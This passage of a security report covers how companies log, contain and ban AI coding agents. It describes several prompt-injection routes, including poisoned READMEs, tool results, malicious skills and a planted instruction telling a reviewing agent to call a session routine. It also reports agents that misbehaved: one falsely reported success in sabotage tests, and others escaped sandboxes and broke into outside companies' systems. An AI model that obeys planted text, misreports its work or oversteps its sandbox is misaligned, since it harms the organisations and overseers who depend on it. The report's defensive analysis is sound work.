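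### DTEX's claim that agents are "highly observable"

DTEX is more optimistic. After testing Cowork and the Claude browser plugin, it says that agent activity is highly observable to anyone who focuses on behaviour, and that AI agents change "execution, not observability". But CyberScoop noted in its report on the research that a company that doesn't log prompts may be unable to tell whether an agent misbehaved on its own or followed a malicious instruction.

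DTEX could easily recognise Cowork. In every run, Cowork listed the computer's running programs to look for rival coding tools such as Cursor, and DTEX sees no legitimate reason for this step. DTEX could also read the browser plugin's messages to Anthropic's service, in which the agent asked the model to find a particular button or text box, so it could see the agent's immediate goals almost word for word.

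But the original instructions came from a phone, so an investigator could learn that the agent was looking for the button that creates a Salesforce summary without learning what the employee had asked for. DTEX acknowledges this attribution gap.

The claim also rests on favourable conditions, since DTEX knew that an agent was running and what it was doing. DTEX doesn't report how often its detections would flag honest use in a company where thousands of people run Cowork every day, and it warns in its advisory that approving Cowork can raise the background noise and make detection less effective. The tests are good evidence that a company can find out where Cowork is running, but much weaker evidence that it can find the one employee who is using it to steal.

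### When a prompt shows intent

A prompt can be unusually direct evidence of intent, as when an employee types "find every customer whose contract ends this year and send the list to my personal email before I resign." Cowork gives all the events that follow a prompt the same identifier, so an investigator can trace an upload back to the request that led to it. The log also shows whether the user approved each action or the settings allowed it automatically, which could help clear an honest employee as well as incriminate a thief.

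Many logs, however, don't include the text of prompts. Current versions of Cowork leave it out of the stream unless administrators turn it on for each device. One Anthropic page says the stream carries only metadata, such as times, tool names and the user's email address, for sessions started on the web or in its mobile app, whatever the administrator chooses. Anthropic's technical reference says the stream does cover tasks that a phone starts on the user's computer through Dispatch. Neither page makes clear whether the stream would include the text of such an instruction, which DTEX couldn't see.

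The Compliance API may fill that gap for some customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts of prompts, responses and tool activity, including phone sessions, each tied to a verified user. The coverage is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes Claude Code on the web and any session run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A company that buys Claude through one of those platforms needs another source. Security staff retrieve the transcripts on request, so they are more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping one in progress.

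The complete text of a prompt shows what the user submitted, but it can be poor evidence of what the user meant. A thief who expects someone to read the log can ask for "a backup of my client notes". The employee whom Anthropic's researcher phished appeared in the log as the author of a prompt that stole his own credentials.

Planted instructions cause the reverse problem, because the user's request is innocent. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result has steered the agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request and no sign of the attack. That would be true of a log with only tool names and times, but it is too pessimistic for one that keeps what the tools returned. Codex can export tool results, and an investigator who had them might find the planted text.

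An agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than the record of its actions, as the sabotage tests showed when Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely reported success. An agent log also doesn't record a theft that the employee carried out by hand or with a personal agent that the company doesn't manage.

### Whose name goes in the record?

If an agent uses the employee's login, most systems record its actions as the employee's. On the laptop, EDR can sometimes tell the two apart by checking which program started the activity. SharePoint's audit log lacks that information when the agent uses the employee's account and session in the usual way, so if the agent downloads 400 files, the log attributes the downloads to the employee.

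Vinay Thakker of KloudStax, in his interview with Help Net Security, rules out borrowed logins. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, should in his view have its own identity with only the permissions for that job. An agent working for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do:

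permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ employee's permissions

Suppose the sales manager can open customer contracts and staff salaries, while the agent's own identity lets it open contracts and support tickets. When the agent works for her, it can open only the contracts, because both of them need to have access. If it downloaded one, the log would show both her name and the agent's.

This improves on a borrowed login because it limits the loss if someone hijacks the agent and lets security staff cut off the agent without locking out the employee. It also allows separate monitoring rules for agents and people, since a download of 400 files might be unusual for the employee but normal for the agent. Unlike the company-wide assistant, it doesn't give employees access to files they couldn't open themselves.

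Thakker would go further for an agent that changes servers and other infrastructure. The agent could propose a change under both identities, but applying it would require a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's change. He says that in the most expensive agent incident he has seen this year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in roughly 36 hours. The bill eventually exposed the spending, but a hijacked agent that takes a few customer records a day wouldn't produce such an obvious sign.

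Even if a log names both the agent and the employee, it doesn't show what the employee wanted. If an attacker plants instructions in a README and the agent follows them and downloads contracts, the log entry looks the same as if the employee had asked for them. To tell the difference, investigators need the employee's prompt and preferably the text the agent read.

Giving an agent a separate identity is harder on a laptop than in a central service. An agent that runs under the employee's account may find her browser session or saved keys and use those instead, as the agents in Sophos's data did with browser credentials. The company has to keep her logins out of the agent's reach, or the agent can bypass its own identity. Cloud services must also support requests that carry both identities. Until they do, an employer may have to match times in the agent's log with times in the service's log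 to tell their actions apart, which is unreliable when the employee and the agent are working at once.

### How much may an employer record?

Prompts can reveal sensitive information unrelated to theft. Employees might ask an agent to draft a message to a union representative, find a medical appointment in their mail or rewrite a complaint about their manager. An employer that stores every prompt will collect some of this information, even if it doesn't want to.

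*Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that the law permits monitoring if the employer has a lawful basis and a clear purpose, and uses the least intrusive means of achieving it. Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because staff may feel unable to refuse. Employers can often rely on their legitimate interests instead, which involves testing whether the interest is legitimate, whether the monitoring is necessary for it, and whether the workers' interests and rights override it.

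Preventing the theft of customer data would probably pass the first test. Storing the full text of every prompt could fail the second test if a record of tool calls and destinations would be enough. If the monitoring is likely to capture information about health, union membership or similar subjects, even by accident, the employer must also meet one of the law's extra conditions for sensitive data.

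The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* doesn't mention prompts to AI agents, but its rules on emails and messages are a reasonable guide. Before monitoring either, an employer must assess the risks to workers in writing. The guidance says that reading the content is hard to justify if monitoring network traffic would be enough. If it wouldn't be, the employer should consider using traffic data to narrow the search. The employer must also tell workers about the monitoring and have a clear policy on when it may look at content.

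Employers can monitor workers secretly only in exceptional cases. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO's conditions include grounds to suspect crime or gross misconduct, approval from senior management and a time limit. Workers can object to monitoring whose legal basis is legitimate interests.

The ICO published this guidance in October 2023 and is reviewing it because of a 2025 change in the law. Employers must also consider human rights, equality and interception law, and other countries have their own rules. The guidance may reflect a common view, since research for the ICO (2023) found 70% of the public would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

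According to the *Copilot* page of NTNU, a Norwegian university, only operations and security staff in the IT department can open the logs of its Microsoft chat assistant. They have to activate their access in three steps, and the system keeps a permanent record of each use. They may use the logs to investigate security incidents and faults that users report, and to respond to legal orders and people's requests for their own data. They may not use the logs to check up on individuals, support decisions about them or investigate cheating.

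A company could adopt a similar rule for agent logs by streaming metadata continuously and opening the text only after an alert. This fits the ICO's preference for starting with less intrusive records, but it depends on accurate alerts. In the illustration above, a rule that wrongly flags 2% of machines would allow security staff to read the prompts of about 200 innocent employees every day.

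## How have organisations contained agents near sensitive systems?

OpenAI runs its Codex agent on its own engineers' computers. In May 2026 it described how it controls that use and published parts of its configuration files, so outsiders can check what some of the settings do. It gave no figures for attacks stopped or data lost, so the account is better evidence of which controls OpenAI considers sensible than of how well they work. Other organisations have put agents on separate machines, kept them away from sensitive data or banned them.

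### Settings that engineers cannot change

Codex reads its settings from files that set defaults, such as which folders it may write to, and files that set requirements, which administrators enforce and employees can't override. Security teams call this managed configuration, and without it employees could turn the other controls off. OpenAI distributes its requirements from the cloud, through macOS's system for managing company computers, and in files on the machines. They cover the desktop app, the command-line version and the code-editor extension, so an engineer can't avoid them by switching between these.

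One requirement limits Codex to two sandbox modes, one that lets it read files but not change them and one that also lets it write inside approved folders. Codex normally offers a third mode with no sandbox, which users can select with an option nicknamed "yolo". OpenAI's engineers can't select it, even if their commands keep failing. Malware like the Nx script, which started agents with approval prompts off, shouldn't be able to select it either, but could still prompt Codex to search any files the sandbox lets Codex read.

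OpenAI allows broader write access. Its settings make the engineer's whole `~/development` folder writable, so Codex can change any project there without asking. This helps when a fix spans two projects, but malicious instructions in one project's README could lead Codex to alter all the others. OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear whether Codex's protection for the git folder extends to separate projects one level below `~/development`. If it doesn't, a command that damaged a neighbouring project could also damage that project's saved history.

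These requirements apply only to Codex. An engineer who installs a different agent gets that agent's defaults, and an employer with five approved agents has five sets of rules to maintain. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to move some of these controls into the operating system, where administrators would limit a particular agent with the tools they already use to manage accounts and devices.

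### Network rules and logins

Codex can reach Microsoft's login page and any site under openai.com without approval. Every other site needs approval, except pastebin.com, which is always blocked because anyone can post text there and a thief could easily use it to leave stolen code. The ban prevents a hurried engineer or the automated reviewer from approving access.

OpenAI also makes Codex take its web search results from a stored index instead of live pages. An attacker therefore can't change a page and have Codex read the new version a minute later, although the index may already contain poisoned pages. Using the index also removes one way to send out stolen data, which is to put it in the address of a live page that Codex requests.

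One network setting loosens the default by letting Codex connect to programs on the same laptop, which engineers need when they test a website before publishing it. OpenAI's documentation says that this setting also gives wider access to private addresses, which could include servers on the company's internal network. A rule allowing only a single local address would let engineers run the same tests with less exposure.

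Codex stores its own login, and those of its connectors, in the operating system's keyring, an encrypted store for passwords. A script that searches the home folder for plain files of keys won't find them. But the engineer's cloud keys stay wherever the engineer put them. A keyring also protects less well against a program that can get the operating system to open it. In one of Sophos's examples, Claude Code listed the logins held by Windows Credential Manager.

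Engineers must also log in to Codex through ChatGPT, using OpenAI's company workspace. This stops them from running Codex under a personal account, whose activity wouldn't appear in the company's logs. But it controls only Codex's login, so a command that Codex runs could still use a different account. In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the planted instructions included the attacker's key for an approved service. OpenAI allows everything under openai.com and doesn't mention checking whose account receives an upload, so a similar attack might get past these network rules.

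### Routine commands that skip the sandbox

OpenAI lets Codex run some everyday commands outside the sandbox without approval, using rules that match a command's first few words. Its published examples include `gh pr view`, which shows a proposed code change on GitHub, and `kubectl get`, which shows what is running on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. Other rules can block a dangerous command or send it for approval. OpenAI says it wants engineers to get through ordinary work quickly. These tools also need a network connection and the engineer's saved logins, so they would often fail inside the sandbox.

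The commands in the published examples only read data, but reading is enough to cause a leak. Kubernetes can store passwords and keys in objects called secrets, and a command that begins with `kubectl get` can print them. The rule as published would let Codex run such a command without approval whenever the engineer's account can read secrets. OpenAI may limit those accounts or have a stricter rule that it didn't publish. The examples also allow `kubectl logs`, and a program's logs sometimes contain customer data.

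`gh pr view` creates a different risk because Codex reads the description of a proposed change. On a public project, a stranger can write that description and hide instructions in it.

An employer who copies these rules could allow only the commands that list running programs and require approval for the rest. Giving the agent a Kubernetes account that can't read secrets is more dependable, because it blocks access however the agent words the command.

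### Logs that another agent reads first

Codex exports no logs by default. If an administrator turns on log export, the logs omit the text of prompts unless the administrator also enables it. OpenAI records its own employees' prompts, but its documentation advises companies to leave prompts out unless their policy explicitly permits storing them.

When security software on a laptop flags something Codex did, an AI triage agent examines the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and the network decisions. It sends its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs a response. This could make the many false alarms that agents cause much quicker to check. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 machines, checking 200 false alarms a day took about 50 hours, at 15 minutes each. If the triage agent's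 notes cut each check to three minutes, the work would take 10 hours a day.

The triage agent is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, because the logs it reads can contain text that an attacker wrote. For example, a poisoned README might contain an instruction for any reviewing agent to describe the session as routine maintenance. OpenAI's staff can catch this if they look at the underlying records, but probably not if they read only the agent's summary. OpenAI doesn't say how often the triage agent is wrong.

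OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network rules block or interrupt Codex, and where it still needs to adjust them. This is useful even when there are no attacks, because people have a reason to bypass a rule that interrupts legitimate work every day.

Two months after OpenAI published its account, it admitted that two of its models had escaped a misconfigured sandbox during a benchmark test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change the way* asked security specialists what other companies should learn from it. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint would ask whether a company can prove what the agent accessed and how quickly it can stop the agent. She said "was it sandboxed?" is the wrong question. The escape happened in a test environment, so it doesn't show that the settings on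 engineers' laptops failed, but it is a reason not to assume that a company applies its published settings everywhere it runs agents.

### A separate machine for the agent

NVIDIA says its IT department set up a cloud virtual machine for every employee so that Codex runs there instead of on their laptop. The employee types requests into the Codex app, which connects to the virtual machine over SSH, a standard encrypted way to operate a remote computer. Codex's commands run on the virtual machine and can't reach the files, browser sessions or saved keys on the laptop unless somebody copies them across. More than 10,000 employees had early access, including staff in finance, legal and human resources. OpenAI's *How NVIDIA engineers and researchers build with Codex* (2026) reports that 40,000 had access by May.

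NVIDIA's agents work with real company data, so running them on a separate machine doesn't by itself protect that data. The agents can also read production systems but can't change them, which would prevent a deletion like the one in the Kiro outage. NVIDIA has a zero-data-retention policy as well, which usually means that the AI provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. If an agent sends a password to the model by mistake, the password then doesn't stay on the provider's servers.

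Neither limit stops a hijacked agent from reading customer data in a production system and sending it to an attacker. Whether one could do so depends on where the virtual machines can connect, which NVIDIA doesn't describe. It says only that employees connect to approved machines. Its announcement is largely an advertisement for OpenAI's model and the NVIDIA hardware the model runs on, so the missing detail isn't surprising.

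OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users install themselves and extend with downloadable add-ons called skills. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) calls it unsuitable for a standard work computer, because it can download strangers' code, read strangers' text and act on both with saved credentials. Microsoft advises organisations that want to evaluate it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, create accounts just for the agent and give it only non-sensitive data.

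Microsoft describes an attack that shows why running an agent on a separate machine isn't enough. An attacker publishes a malicious skill, and an employee or the agent installs it. The skill takes the agent's login tokens and uses them through normal services, where the activity looks like ordinary automation. It then adds a scheduled task or gives an outside application permission to use the account. Deleting the skill removes neither, so Microsoft advises rebuilding the machine regularly, and immediately if anything looks wrong. Microsoft also tells security teams to review permissions in cloud accounts, because a rebuild doesn't cancel them.

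Microsoft says the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all. The rest of its advice relies on security products, many of which Microsoft sells, but this recommendation doesn't require buying anything.

UiPath, which sells automation software, found that some employees were asking to try OpenClaw and others were installing it without telling anyone. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine that an employee can start with one command. OpenClaw runs inside it under its own restricted account, with add-ons and most messaging channels switched off. UiPath installs new versions of OpenClaw a few days late so that other users have time to discover a malicious release, though the delay would also postpone an urgent security fix.

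UiPath's virtual machine sends its logs to Microsoft's cloud using a token that expires after at most seven days. A small program in front of OpenClaw checks the token's expiry date and blocks the employee when the token is about to expire. The employee has to renew it before using the agent again, so nobody can let the logging lapse unnoticed. As UiPath describes it, the program checks the token's date but doesn't confirm that the logs are arriving.

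UiPath acknowledges gaps in its containment. OpenClaw's account has access to Docker, which could easily give it full control of the virtual machine. The company doesn't yet monitor all network traffic from the machine, and it hasn't added defences aimed at the model itself. It recommends dedicated accounts for the services OpenClaw uses, and read-only access where possible, but leaves both to the employee.

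### Keeping agents away from sensitive data

The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for the department's engineers, requires them to keep sensitive, personal and classified data away from AI tools unless they have explicit approval. They may use only approved tools, and a person must review AI-assisted work before it reaches production. The Home Office's *Use AI tools* says that most of its engineers use GitHub Copilot in their code editor, and that the uses include trials of agents that write code on their own.

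Defra, the UK's environment department, allows staff to give ChatGPT and Gemini only information that is already public. A February 2026 version of its guidance listed Claude Code as under review and not approved for use.

A rule about what to share is much easier to follow with a chatbot than with an agent, which may open files the user never chose. An engineer could make a harmless request and still break the rule if the agent reads a configuration file containing live passwords, as the assistant in NordLayer's first case did. The employer has to enforce the rule by limiting which files the agent can open, or run the agent on a machine that holds no sensitive data.

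To do either, the employer must know which projects are sensitive. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* reports Chang Sau Sheong, the chief technology officer of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, as saying that government code can't stay safe unless governments classify it as they already classify data. Under such a scheme, an agent might work freely on a public website's code but have no access to the tax system's. Someone would still have to check projects with a low classification for sensitive material, since developers do leave passwords in them.

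Singapore is also building a registry of agents for its 150,000 public officers, which will track who owns each agent and what it does, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI coding assistant strategy* gives teams more freedom by letting them choose any tool from an approved list, but it requires everyone using a coding agent to use the ministry's standard prompts. Those prompts may improve the agent's behaviour, but like any written instruction, they can't stop it from opening a file.

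The Swiss bank Pictet has given about 700 people access to Claude Code and Claude Cowork in stages, Anthropic says in a customer story. The agents can handle business data, but the bank keeps the processing in the EU and Switzerland, behind a purpose-built gateway. This addresses a bank's legal concern about where the model's provider handles the data, but it doesn't control which files an agent can open on an employee's laptop.

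### Bans

CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* bans staff at the technology company from installing the AI agent OpenClaw, or anything associated with it, on company devices. Staff also can't connect a personal device running OpenClaw to the company's network, link the agent to their work email or give it company information, including screenshots and meeting notes. Anyone who has already used OpenClaw must disconnect it and tell the security team, which can then replace exposed keys.

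The rule about personal devices matters because an employee could link OpenClaw to the company's mail from a home computer. But the notice relies mostly on people obeying it, with technical blocking promised for later, "as appropriate".

Other employers have made similar decisions. A Meta executive warned his team that they could be fired for having OpenClaw on their usual work laptops, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. In March 2026, Chinese state-run companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some of them said that certain employees couldn't install it even on personal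 phones that used the company's network, which The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) also reports. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a Chinese government body published security guidelines for OpenClaw in the same period, which suggests that the authorities expected others to keep using it.

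These bans cover one product and its relatives, and none rules out coding agents in general. A ban on a named product is also hard to enforce when the name changes. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and Microsoft's suggested search for it checks the programs running on company computers for all three names. An employee could avoid that search by renaming the program.

Bans can also make agents harder to monitor. In its guidance on AI coding assistants, the UK Government warns senior officials that prohibiting or delaying the tools could lead staff to use them without permission or oversight. It also expects a ban to reduce productivity and make developers less happy. The silent installations at UiPath suggest that unapproved use is a realistic worry. A ban is still reasonable for a product like OpenClaw, which Microsoft says has limited built-in security, especially if the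 employer offers a safer agent that does much of the same work.

### Six cyber agencies and Anthropic disagree about access

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Anthropic, by contrast, now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

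The agencies' main reason is that the risks combine. An agent with too many permissions may behave unexpectedly, pass a bad result to another agent and leave records too confusing for anyone to find the cause. The more authority an organisation gives its agents, the harder these combinations become to predict and contain. The agencies also think the security tools, standards and tests for agents are immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They suggest that some repetitive work doesn't need an agent, because the organisation could simplify the process or stop doing it.

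The agencies' advice allows organisations to expand their use of agents, but recommends starting with small, clearly defined tasks, widening access in stages and withdrawing it after failures. The agencies would refuse access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry, and hold every request to delete logs until a person approves it. They say the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. For high-impact actions, they recommend human approval and credentials issued only when the agent needs them. This seems inconsistent with their rule about low-risk tasks, and presumably they expect some organisations to give agents riskier work than they advise.

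Anthropic argues that agents have become less likely to fail and can now do work that once took a person or a whole team, so companies give up more each year by refusing to use them. It thinks the balance of benefits and risks now strongly favours adoption, as long as a company can limit the damage from a failure. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too great, but it expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defences improve.

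Both sides have incentives to reach the conclusions they did. Anthropic sells agents. The agencies would face criticism after a major breach but aren't harmed by slower software development. They also write for a much wider audience, including defence bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, few of which employ the people who built the model they use.

Whether Anthropic or the agencies are right depends largely on whether the organisation can undo the harm. If Claude takes down an internal service, Anthropic's engineers can usually restart it after the company loses some hours of work, so Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive there, provided its engineers have tested that they can restore the service. The agencies' caution is the better default for customers' medical records, because nobody can get them back once an agent has sent them out. Anthropic doesn't say how many outages Claude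 has caused or whether this routine access extends to customers' data, so its experience can't settle whether agents should have such access to medical records.

Events in July also support the agencies' position. ITPro reports that Anthropic's engineers mistakenly gave agents internet access during tests, and the agents broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic says that those agents ran without its standard safeguards and that the newest model stopped once it recognised that the environment was real. Even so, an experienced developer set the boundary wrongly, and Anthropic's case for wide access depends on setting it correctly.

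The agencies' rule can be hard to apply to a coding agent because a low-risk task can come with high-risk access. Fixing failing login tests is low-risk, but an agent doing it on an ordinary laptop also gets access to the developer's cloud keys. An employer that classifies only the task would approve this arrangement, even though it goes against the agencies' warning about broad access.

### Four incidents on one developer's laptop

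Suppose that a developer works on a shopping site. Her laptop holds the site's source code and a cloud key that can change its servers, and her agent can look up customer records through a connector. The company has 40,000 customers. It has set up five controls:

- **File limits:** the agent's tools and commands can use the project folder but can't open the rest of her home folder.
- **Egress control:** the agent can send data only to the model's provider, the package registry, the company's code host and the customer database.
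- **Credential separation:** a proxy outside the sandbox holds the cloud key and uses it only for requests that read the servers' status. The connector can read up to 200 customer records a day and can't change any.
- **Approval:** an automated reviewer checks requests to cross these limits, and a colleague approves changes to live systems.
- **Monitoring:** security software watches the laptop, and the company keeps a separate copy of the agent's log, including prompts and tool results.

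In the first incident, the employee asks the agent to copy customer records to her private online storage. In the second, she asks it to clear out old test orders, but it tries to delete real ones. In the third, a README tells the agent to send the cloud key and the source code to an outside server. In the fourth, she runs a prompt from someone posing as a colleague, and one step in it sends the cloud key to an outside address.

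| Incident | File limits | Egress control | Credential separation | Approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee | Little help, since the records come through the connector | Blocks the agent's upload, but not one from her own browser | Limits the agent to 200 records a day | Little help if the reviewer defers to her request | Links her prompt to the records, if she used the agent |
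| Agent's error | Protects other files, but not the database | No help, since the database is an approved destination | Prevents the deletion, since the connector can only read | Likely to help if the colleague checks which orders the agent chose | Shows which orders it tried to delete |
| Injected instruction | Hides the key file, but not the source code | Blocks the outside server, but code could leave through the code host | Leaves no key to steal | May help, since she never asked for a transfer | Shows the attempt and the README behind it |
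| Phished prompt | Hides the key file | Blocks the outside address | Leaves no key to steal | Little help, since the request looks like hers | Shows the attempt, but names her as its author |

Credential separation helps in every row, so it would be a sensible place for this company to start. With a cap of 200 records a day, the agent would need 200 days to copy the whole customer database, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing. But if the employee can log in to the database herself without a cap, she can export everything in an afternoon. The company therefore has to cap her account as well, or put the cap on the database itself.

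The table also depends on the agent's commands staying inside the limits. If the company copied OpenAI's rule for `kubectl get` and her Kubernetes account could read secrets, an injected instruction could make the agent collect production passwords without accessing the key file. Egress control would still block the outside server, but the passwords would already be in the conversation with the model. The agent could then write them into a file and publish it through the code host.

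Moving her agent to a cloud machine would keep it from reaching the rest of the laptop, but little in the table would change if the company connected that machine to the same database and code host. Limiting the agent to non-sensitive data would mean removing the connector. This would protect the customer records from the agent in all four incidents, but she would have to look them up by hand. A ban would prevent the agent's error but wouldn't stop her from stealing the records herself. If she responded by installing her own agent, none of the five controls would have been set up for it.
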